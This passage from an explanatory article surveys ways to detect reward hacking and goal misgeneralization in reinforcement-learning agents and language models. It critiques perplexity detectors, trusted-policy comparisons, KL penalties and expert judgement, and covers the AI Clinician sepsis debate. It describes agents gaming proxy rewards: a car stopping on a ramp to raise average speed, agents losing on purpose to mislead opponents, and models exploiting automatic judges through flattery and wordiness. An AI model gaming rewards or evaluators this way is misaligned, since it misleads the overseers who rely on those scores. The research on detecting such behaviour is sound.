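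They later reviewed 50 episodes in which only one or two detectors had fired. They judged 24% to be noise and the rest to be hacking of a mixed or new kind, such as agents that lost early on purpose to mislead an opponent's model of them. If that sample is typical, the three-vote rule misses a good deal of real hacking.

### What the figures imply

The study doesn't report the approximate figures in this paragraph, but they follow from its published percentages. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the 2,156 episodes, or about 459, and classified 18.7% of those as objective misalignment, or about 86. With a recall of 0.812, the detector caught about 70 of the 86. With a precision of 0.776, it must have raised about 90 flags, of which about 20 were wrong. The other 2,070 or so episodes had no objective misalignment, so the false-positive rate is about 1%.

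Misalignment is probably much rarer in an agent that has passed its tests than it was in this study, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be false alarms. Suppose misalignment occurs in one episode per 1,000. Among 100,000 episodes, the detector would catch about 81 of the 100 misaligned ones and raise about 970 false alarms, a false alarm rate of about 1%. Its precision would fall from 78% in the study to about 8%. Someone would have to review about 13 flagged episodes to find one real case, which may be acceptable for a delivery robot but not for a system that shuts down at every flag.

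A false-positive rate of 1% is also lower than expected for a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean. If the perplexity of normal episodes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would exceed that threshold, giving about 47 false alarms instead of 20 and a precision of about 60%. The 1% rate is still possible because the real distribution may have a thinner upper tail.

The recall is also uncertain because it was measured on only 86 cases. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Shihab and colleagues report about 3, based on how much the result varied between five parts of the data.

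The AUROC is harder to explain. Every misaligned episode that the detector flags has a higher score than every other episode that it doesn't flag. Pairs of this kind are always in the right order, and their share of all pairs is recall × (1 − false-positive rate). If the detector scored all the labelled episodes and used one threshold, then

AUROC ≥ recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

The reported values for two of the detectors just miss this minimum:

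| Detector | Recall | Implied false-positive rate | Lowest possible AUROC | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective misalignment | 0.812 | 1.0% | 0.804 | 0.798 |
| Specification gaming | 0.871 | 1.7% | 0.856 | 0.847 |

The gaps are small, but the minimum AUROC is an extreme case. It requires every misaligned episode the detector misses to score lower than every harmless episode it passes, and every harmless episode it wrongly flags to score higher than every misaligned one it catches. If the order of these pairs were random, the AUROC for objective misalignment would be about 0.90. Sampling error doesn't explain the gaps either, because the inequality holds for any set of episodes.

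There are at least two possible explanations. Because the thresholds adjust to each environment, a single AUROC computed across environments could be lower than the formula allows. Alternatively, the researchers may have tested each detector on a selection of episodes in which its own category was much more common than 86 in 2,156. If half the episodes were misaligned, the same precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 23% and, if the remaining pairs were in random order, an AUROC of about 0.79, close to the reported 0.798.

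With a false-positive rate of 23% and one misaligned episode per 1,000, precision would be about 0.3% instead of 8%. Designers who want to use the detector therefore need to measure its false-positive rate on their own harmless episodes.

### The same figures under a new method

In July 2026, a revised version of the study appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2026*. Its main subject is a different method, the Evaluator Stress Test (EST), which checks whether an AI system is exploiting weaknesses in whatever scores it. For a language model, EST changes the format of an answer, separately changes its content, and measures how much the score from an automatic judge drops each time:

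G = drop from changing the format / (drop from changing the format + drop from changing the content)

If changing the format lowers an answer's score by 3 points and changing the content lowers it by 1, G is 0.75, ignoring the small constant that the full formula adds to the denominator. This is above the usual threshold of 0.6, so EST treats the answer as gaming the judge.

According to the abstract, EST achieves 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on the 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes, but these are the 2025 figures for the six-detector ensemble. The appendix on reinforcement learning repeats them to three decimal places, adds confidence intervals, and describes the same six detectors. The central idea of EST is to change something and measure how the score responds, and none of the six detectors does this. The figures are therefore evidence about the old ensemble. They do not replicate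 the 2025 result or show how well EST works in reinforcement learning.

The abstract reports a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% for language models, but these figures are identical to the results for one of 32 test conditions, in which a small model wrote summaries for a GPT-4 judge. Elsewhere, Shihab and colleagues give 71.7% and 75.2% as the overall results.

The action-sequence detector hasn't changed. The appendix gives the same formula, run length of three actions and threshold of two standard deviations, and the detector's precision, recall and AUROC are the same.

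In the appendix, Shihab and colleagues examined 50 false positives and 50 false negatives. In 42% of the false positives, the ensemble had flagged a new but legitimate strategy as objective misalignment, particularly early in training, when behaviour varies a lot. For example, the detector flagged the unusual action sequence of a HalfCheetah agent that tried running backwards, but the experiment eventually improved energy efficiency by 12%.

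These errors are hard to reconcile with the other results. The ensemble's precision and recall imply about 103 false positives among the labelled episodes, and 42% of those would be about 43. But the objective-misalignment detector's precision and recall imply only about 20 false positives. The 50 examples may not have been a random sample, or the detector may raise more false alarms than its reported precision implies. The appendix also gives an overall false-positive rate of 18%, whereas the ensemble's precision and recall on the labelled set imply about 6%.

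Both versions report that varying the perplexity threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations above the mean changed F1 by up to 0.06, more than varying any other setting they list did. However, the 2026 version calls a different setting the most sensitive. Both also report that the ensemble's F1 stayed above 0.75 in every combination of settings the researchers tried (243, according to the 2026 version). A drop of 0.06 from 0.800 would take the ensemble's F1 to 0.74, so the two results are consistent only if the 0.06 refers to something else, such as this detector's own F1 or an increase.

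The new version adds another baseline, which measures how much an agent's choices differ from those of a model trained to imitate experts. This baseline has an F1 of 0.705, slightly better than the autoencoder's 0.696, but the text still calls the autoencoder the strongest baseline.

Other researchers would need the original data and code to resolve these discrepancies. Shihab and colleagues announce the release of the labelled episodes in their abstract, but they still write that the code "will be released upon acceptance". In the checklist published with the paper, they also state that they did not include the full instructions to annotators.

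### Adding the state

The most obvious improvement is to estimate the probability of each action from the agent's situation instead of its last two actions. Suppose an agent takes 10 steps to the wrong corner, and in 3 of them it turns away from the cheese where 95% of normal agents would turn towards it. If each of those turns has a probability of 0.05 and each other step has a probability of 0.9, the agent's perplexity is about 2.6, compared with 1.1 for an agent that takes the same number of steps but makes the usual turns. With probabilities based only on previous actions, both agents had a perplexity of about 2.

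Comparing an agent's actions with normal episodes can reveal that it is heading for the corner instead of the cheese only if those episodes include mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and the agents still fetch it. If they come from training mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, walking to the corner is normal. And if the recorded state includes the position of the cheese, a maze with the cheese elsewhere is unusual before the agent has taken a step, so the detector might flag every agent in that maze, including the ones that go straight to the cheese.

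Most research on detectors that use states aims instead to identify changes in an agent's sensors, motors or surroundings since training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight such detectors on a simulated moon lander, training them on clean episodes and testing them on episodes with nine kinds of artificial disturbance. Its record of each step contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. *TrajAD* (2026), a method for finding errors made by language-model agents, also records the observation that follows each action.

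One of the eight detectors predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It uses several neural networks, each sampling several predictions. Its score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest prediction. If the lander fires its left engine and doesn't tilt, the score is high, even if the lander's position and speed would be ordinary at another moment.

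Another detector, the cumulative sum, could help find a short deviation hidden in a long episode. At each step, it adds the amount by which some measure of deviation exceeds its usual level plus a small allowance, and it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. In the maze, the measure could be −log₂ of each action's probability, with a usual level of 1 and an allowance of 0.5. An action with a probability of 0.5 then lowers the total by 0.5, while one with a probability of 0.05 raises it by about 2.8. Ten of these unlikely actions in a row bring the total to at least 28, whether the episode lasts 40 steps or 1,000. The same ten actions scattered through a long episode would produce a much lower total.

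In the lander tests, several detectors reliably flagged corrupted observations and abrupt changes in conditions. Delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to detect.

### Comparing like with like

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their own detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards from the next state to the previous one. At each step t, it computes the difference i between the two log probabilities and compares it with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) for the same step of clean episodes:

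z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The detector then averages z over the last 20 steps. It responds to unusually low values as well as high ones because of the absolute value. The same change to the perplexity test would place the endless loop 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, enough to flag it. The good shortcut would still be 6.7 standard deviations away, and the walk to the corner would still look normal.

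Comparing scores at the same step matters because detector scores often rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a fault begins at step 167 of 500 and researchers compare the scores after that step with those before it, they may mistake the ordinary rise for a successful detection. Mittag and colleagues instead compare the score at step 300, for example, with the score at step 300 of a clean episode with the same random seed. In the earlier lander tests, this lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than chance. Under the usual before-and-after comparison, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault in episodes that had none.

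Shihab and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving each episode a single perplexity. But their method raises false alarms early in training, which suggests a similar problem on a longer timescale, because an agent's normal behaviour changes as it learns. They propose different thresholds for early and late training.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958, but most of its success doesn't come from the idea it is named after. A version with only the forward model did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using that version. Including the actions improved the AUROC by only 0.010, while averaging over 20 steps instead of one improved it by 0.040 in tests with disturbances of medium severity.

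When its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal steps, ACTI also flags 12.8% of normal ones. If one step in 1,000 were abnormal, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

### Faults and wrong goals

A detector that predicts the next state is poorly suited to finding a wrong goal. If an agent walks to the corner because it has learned the wrong goal, each step still has the result the model predicts. When the agent steps left, it ends up one square to the left. Mittag and colleagues note that, more generally, transition models fail to detect an agent in unfamiliar territory if each transition remains predictable.

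They therefore also tested a score that measures how far each state-action pair is from those in clean episodes. Adding this score to ACTI brought no discernible benefit, but the disturbances in their tests were faults, not wrong goals. The score might be more useful for detecting an agent that heads for the corner, since it soon reaches squares that agents on their way to the cheese rarely visit. But it would also flag an agent that has found a good new route through those squares.

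Some anomaly detectors try to infer the goal. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that learn a reward from expert demonstrations and estimate a reward for each of an agent's transitions. Such methods could flag a skilled agent that has a different goal, and could pass an agent that acts strangely but earns a high estimated reward. However, different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the results depend heavily on the examples used for learning. One approach in the paper learns a common reward from the behaviour of the majority and treats the rest as outliers, so if most agents pursue the wrong goal, it would flag those that pursue the intended one.

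Another approach is to evaluate an experience by what the agent would learn from it, rather than by how unusual it is. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that checks each transition before the agent trains on it. The method compares a policy that learns from the transition with one that doesn't, scoring both with a fixed estimate of future reward based on what the agent has learned so far. The agent trains on the transition only if doing so doesn't lower the score. This test should reject transitions that teach the agent to exploit the reward, but it can accept a good shortcut however unusual it is.

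Opryshko and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking in four grid worlds and three modified MuJoCo tasks while the agents continued to improve at the intended task. The method needs initial transitions without hacking to learn what the designers want. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected these in a safe version of the environment where the exploit wasn't available. The method therefore suits a faulty reward better than a misgeneralized goal. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze the agent trains in, even transitions without hacking fit both goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and the estimate of future reward may favour the corner too.

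## Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Perplexity tests compare an agent with records of normal episodes. Designers sometimes have a better basis for comparison, a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable. This policy gives a probability for every action in any situation, including situations that no recorded episode reached. At each step, designers can check whether it would have acted differently from the unknown agent in the same situation.

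### When more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this comparison into a benchmark. Researchers had often observed reward hacking, but according to Pan and colleagues nobody had studied it systematically. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

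Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others replaced one measure with another, such as using average speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right thing in only part of the road network. As the agents' neural networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them.

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Agents with smaller networks merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stop their car on the ramp. If 19 cars drive at 25 metres per second while one merges at 20, the average is 24.75. If that car stops and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes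 its commute.

Pan and colleagues call these abrupt shifts phase transitions. Designers who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected larger ones to keep merging politely. True reward also fell when the Riverraid agent trained for longer and when the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely.

The insulin task is a less obvious failure. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because they take the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though many doctors would call the same policy an improvement.

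### How Polynomaly works

Because the shifts come with so little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task, Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy and a collection of unknown ones, and has to separate the acceptable policies from the problematic ones without seeing the true reward. Their own detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy for 5 episodes in traffic or 32 in the COVID simulation.
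2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the COVID simulation, take the state that the unknown policy has reached and compute both policies' action probabilities there.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

They tried two distances. Let P be the unknown policy's probabilities, Q the trusted policy's, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

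JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p · log₂(p/m).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly M predicts actions drawn from P. The other distance, named after Hellinger, is

H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)².

Suppose an agent can brake or accelerate. The unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the trusted policy with probability 0.5, so P is (0.9, 0.1), Q is (0.5, 0.5) and M is (0.7, 0.3). The two KL terms are 0.168 and 0.126, which gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.147 bits. The Hellinger formula gives 0.106. Both measures are 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The usual Hellinger distance is the square root of 0.106, which is 0.325. Taking the root doesn't change which of two steps looks more unusual, but it can change which of two policies has the higher mean.

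One of the researchers labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and excluded the ambiguous ones. Excluding them makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The percentages below are AUROCs.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
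| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task. On the COVID task, the one based on mean Jensen-Shannon divergence does slightly worse than chance.

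These percentages are based on very few policies. The bottleneck task has 9 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which make 27 pairs, so an AUROC of 88.9% means the detector put 24 pairs in the right order. Each acceptable policy appears in 9 of the 27 pairs, so a different score for one acceptable policy could change the AUROC by as much as 33 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 that each detector achieves at any threshold. On the first merging task, all three detectors score 0.824, which is no better than flagging all ten policies. The range detector's 0.857 on the bottleneck task is also no better than flagging every policy.

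### What a mean can hide

The range does much better than the mean on the COVID task. Pan and colleagues don't test why, but a plausible explanation is that a few decisive steps get lost in the mean, as they can in the perplexity of a long episode. Each day the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions. The larger network tightens them earlier than the smaller one, before there are clear signs of infection, and a handful of days may account for most of the difference between the two. Tightening early keeps both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it could provoke unrest.

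Suppose a problematic policy differs from the trusted one by 0.9 on 5 days out of 200 and by 0.02 on the rest. Its mean distance is 0.042. A harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a higher mean, so a detector that uses the mean ranks the harmless policy as more anomalous. Ranking by the range, which is the largest daily distance minus the smallest, gives the correct order, because the range is 0.88 for the problematic policy and 0 for the harmless one.

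The range has the opposite weakness, because a policy that differs from the trusted one by the same large amount at every step also has a range of 0. On the task where speed replaces commuting time, the mean is barely better than chance and the range does better, even though by this reasoning the mean should be good at detecting a car that stops on the ramp and stays there. The explanation therefore fits the COVID result better than the traffic results.

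The trusted policy itself may be part of the problem. On that traffic task, it was a network with a single layer of only four units. The detector uses the trusted policy's probabilities in states that the unknown policy reached. Because the trusted policy normally merges, it has probably had little experience of standing still on a ramp, so its probabilities there could be close to arbitrary.

### A better policy is also different

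The main objection to this approach is that the distance between an agent's policy and the trusted policy doesn't indicate which is better. Pan and colleagues chose trusted policies with acceptable but not maximal reward. Any policy that does much better than the trusted one has to act differently in some situations, and the detector can't distinguish this from doing worse.

A difference from a trusted policy does not by itself show that an agent is hacking its reward, as a small game from Opryshko and colleagues illustrates. An agent moves a box up or down by stepping on arrows, and its designers want the box to go up. One version of the game adds a cell at the bottom that gives a bonus of 5, and an agent that keeps collecting the bonus pushes the box down. In another version, the agent can collect the same bonus and still move the box up. A trusted policy from the game without a bonus would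 differ from the bonus-collecting agent in both versions, but only the first agent is hacking its reward.

Never departing from the reference policy can also hurt performance. In their three robot tasks, Opryshko and colleagues found that a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did substantially worse than agents that kept learning.

An agent can also resemble the trusted policy because both have the same fault. If people checked the trusted policy only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, it too may always go to the corner, and comparing an agent with it may not reveal that fault. Records of normal episodes have the same limitation.

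It seems best to treat a large distance from the trusted policy as a reason to look at what the agent did. This is useful when there are too many policies to inspect and most stay close to the trusted one. It is much less useful during training, when agents are supposed to improve and may move away from the trusted policy as they do.

### Comparing the states that policies visit

Comparing action probabilities can also miss large differences in outcome. Suppose a robot passes a door at every step and can't come back once it goes through. The trusted policy goes through with probability 0.1% at each step, and the unknown policy with probability 2%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence at the door is only 0.008 bits, about a twentieth of the value in the braking example. But after 100 steps, the robot has a 10% chance of being on the other side under the trusted policy and an 87% chance under the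 unknown policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In the robot example, the two occupancy measures differ widely because one robot spends far more time behind the door.

One definition of reward hacking compares a policy with a trusted base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is correlated with short commutes when people drive normally, because they hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, but the correlation breaks down once an agent does so.

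This definition fits an earlier finding by Pan and colleagues, who saw reward hacking even where the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. It also sets a clear threshold, but a lenient one if the base policy is poor. An agent that pursues the wrong goal but still beats such a policy is not hacking its reward under this definition, even if it deviates systematically from what its designers intended.

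Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy which stays close to the base policy's states can't go far wrong. Measure the gain in each reward over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It equals (the new policy's occupancy ÷ the base policy's occupancy − 1), averaged over the new policy's time. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.375 standard deviations.

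The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is especially sensitive to places that the base policy rarely visits. If an agent spends 10% of its time where the base policy spends 1%, χ² is 0.82 and the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.14. If the base policy spends only 0.1% of its time there, χ² rises to 9.8 but the KL divergence rises only to 0.37.

Penalising differences in action probabilities gives no such guarantee. For almost any penalty of this kind, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which a policy improves the penalised proxy but lowers true reward. In their construction, which resembles the example of the robot at the door, the policy leaves a state at twice the usual rate.

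They trained agents on a flawed proxy with a penalty for departing from the base policy. They reused three of the earlier tasks, but in the insulin task they made patient health the true reward and put the cost of insulin into the proxy, roughly the reverse of the 2022 arrangement. In the tomato grid world, a robot is meant to water tomatoes, but it can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty strength, and higher is better.

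| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The insulin result is the clearest evidence for comparing states. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. This looks harmless in the action probabilities, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on actions never outperformed the base policy, while a penalty on states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the traffic experiment, the advantage was small, and a χ² penalty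 on states alone did worse than one on actions.

The penalty also needs the right strength. In traffic, the best setting gave a true reward of −1.15, but a quarter of that strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best setting using the true reward. Their theory recommends a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which designers also can't compute exactly without the true reward.

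The objection about better policies also applies to comparing states. In the pandemic task, the best penalty of any kind reached −10.24, about a fifth of the way from the base policy to the policy trained on the true reward. The guarantee excludes any policy that visits a state the base policy never visits, such as one that takes a shortcut through a new corridor. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a policy improves both rewards without leaving familiar states, but the formula still can't confirm any gain.

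These experiments test training penalties, not detectors. To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and its output approximates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. Designers could presumably use the same output to score an unknown policy, and Polynomaly would be an obvious test.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the method is also limited by optimising against one fixed proxy. Its alternative trains the agent to do well under the worst proxy that has the required correlation, so the result depends less on which proxy the designers wrote.

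### Language models and their reference models

Developers of language models already make this kind of comparison. When they train a model on a reward learned from human preferences, they usually penalize its KL divergence from a reference model, typically the same model before this training. A large divergence therefore seems like a natural warning sign.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the KL divergence is the same whether actions or states are compared. This is because the state is the prompt and the text so far, and only one sequence of words leads to each state. They expect the two divergences to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment also affects what happens next.

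There are good reasons to expect reward hacking and drift from the reference model to go together, though probably not in every case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a high proxy reward tends to reflect real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. But the paper also lists wordiness and flattery among the most common exploits. A reference model already produces some wordy and flattering answers, so a model could probably use these exploits without drifting far.

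A limit on drift doesn't reliably prevent hacking either. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with the best KL penalty they found, and had GPT-4o mini compare its answers with the reference model's. Over five runs, the trained model won between 12% and 54% of the comparisons, and in one run it hacked its reward despite the penalty. With a χ² penalty, it won between 52% and 54% in all five runs.

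Reward hacking also does not start at a fixed amount of divergence. A model can diverge from its reference without any training if it writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for 4 answers and 1.84 for 16, and it always increases with n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the divergence grows. It may rise and then fall, which is reward hacking, but it may also fall and then rise. The same divergence can therefore be safe for one combination of model and reward and too high for another, and finding out which requires measuring the true reward.

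More recently, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tracked the main directions in which training changed a model's parameters, instead of how far its answers moved. These directions shifted substantially more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. This partly answers the objection about better policies, since a model in a clean run is also learning something new. When they confined training to the directions of a clean reference, models learning mathematical reasoning still came to exploit shortcuts, but they started later and kept more of their performance on the task. Designers also need a reference that they already know to be clean.

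## Expert judgement and expert disagreement

Designers who have no trusted policy for comparison can ask people who know the task to judge the agent's behaviour. These experts may all reject the behaviour, or they may disagree about whether it was wrong. If every professional Go player dislikes a program's move, either the players or the program must be mistaken, but if only half of them dislike it, the program has not violated any agreed standard.

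Shihab and colleagues list expert disagreement as an indicator of objective misalignment, but their detector doesn't measure it. Their study also can't show how well an expert's objection predicts misalignment, because experts defined the true objectives and decided which episodes counted as misaligned.

### Move 37

AlphaGo is a Go program that DeepMind trained on human games and then on games against itself. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than professionals would normally have played. Some commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the probability that a person would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

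A detector that learned from human games would probably have flagged AlphaGo's move 37, and most experts would have agreed. AlphaGo's win is some evidence that they were wrong, but players can win despite a bad move. A better test would play many games from the same position, half with move 37 and half with the move that professionals preferred, and compare the results. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the comparison would not rely on the program's estimates or the professionals' taste to judge the move.

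In the fourth game, AlphaGo's model also gave Lee's 78th move a very low probability. AlphaGo then played several moves that professionals, this time correctly, thought were poor, and it lost. Professionals were surprised in both games, so their surprise alone could not show whether AlphaGo was playing badly.

### A policy for treating sepsis

Medicine rarely offers a test as clear as a game of Go. Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between the two is still debated.

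Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), used hospital records to learn a policy for choosing the doses. Their method had four main steps:

1. Divide each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour intervals, and sort the intervals into 750 states with similar measurements.
2. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
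3. Estimate from the records how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, to survival or to death.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected reward, where a patient who is alive after 90 days earns 100 points and one who has died loses 100.

The resulting policy, known as the AI Clinician, recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than doctors had given. In records from a second group of hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the policy's recommendations.

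### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original paper, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors. They doubted that leaving patients with sepsis untreated could be better, and suspected a fault in the model or the scoring.

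Researchers who couldn't yet get the original code for a learned treatment policy wrote their own version. It used one-hour intervals and data from 5,366 patients, who had all received both treatments the policy could recommend. The researchers compared its recommendations for one patient with what the doctors did. For much of the period between hours 20 and 35, the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mm Hg, but the policy recommended no treatment. The researchers suspected that it had learned to associate treatment with death, because the sickest patients receive the most treatment and die most often.

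They also criticised the four-hour intervals. Within a single interval, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose of vasopressor. The summary of that interval may then show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor, and the policy could learn that patients with normal blood pressure need the drug.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had examined a different model, trained on a different group of patients, and that a single selected patient couldn't show how the original model behaved. Both points are fair. They also observed that this patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. This suggests the doctors had a reason that the data didn't record.

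The AI Clinician's developers conceded that its four-hour time steps were coarse. They described the system as a proof of concept that needed testing in clinical trials and was far from ready for use on patients.

The dispute about whether the policy had made mistakes was partly a dispute between experts about what good treatment is. Jeter and colleagues considered it harmful to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and argued that the two thirds of patients who never received vasopressors did not need the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this treats doctors' existing practice as the gold standard. They cited a randomised trial in which giving a vasopressor earlier improved control of shock.

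### Why the records could not settle it

The estimated values came from importance sampling, a method for judging a new policy from records of an old one. Each patient's outcome receives a weight

w = Π π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s),

where the product runs over all the intervals in the patient's stay. A patient counts for more if the new policy would have been likely to choose the same treatments. If the new policy always recommends exactly one treatment, a single different choice by the doctor reduces the weight to zero.

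Suppose doctors make the recommended choice in half of all intervals, independently each time. They would match the policy throughout 1 in 16 stays of four intervals, but only 1 in 8,192 stays of 13 intervals. The estimate therefore depends on few patients, most of whom had short stays.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in a similar sepsis policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice could be evaluated on only 167 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors of the paper. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* later had the same problem, with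 an effective sample of 3 out of 2,531 patients.

This also explains why a policy of never treating anyone scores highly. Only patients who received neither treatment match that policy, and they tend to be the healthiest. Komorowski and colleagues gave the same explanation in their reply, but denied that it applied to the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors use. That is a good answer to the suggestion that the AI Clinician owes its score to untreated patients, but it doesn't show that the patients who match its recommendations are typical, or that there are enough of them.

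The low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. The curve was U-shaped with its lowest point at zero, which seemed to support their policy, but a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody produced similar curves. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, and most of the recommended doses are small by comparison, so patients whose actual dose was far from the recommended one were often likely to die anyway.

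In a simulator, researchers can check estimates of a policy's performance by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with simulated sepsis patients, in which the learning algorithm was not given the patients' glucose levels or told whether they had diabetes. The estimates from past records were favourable, but the policy did poorly when the researchers ran it.

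### Reviewing single recommendations

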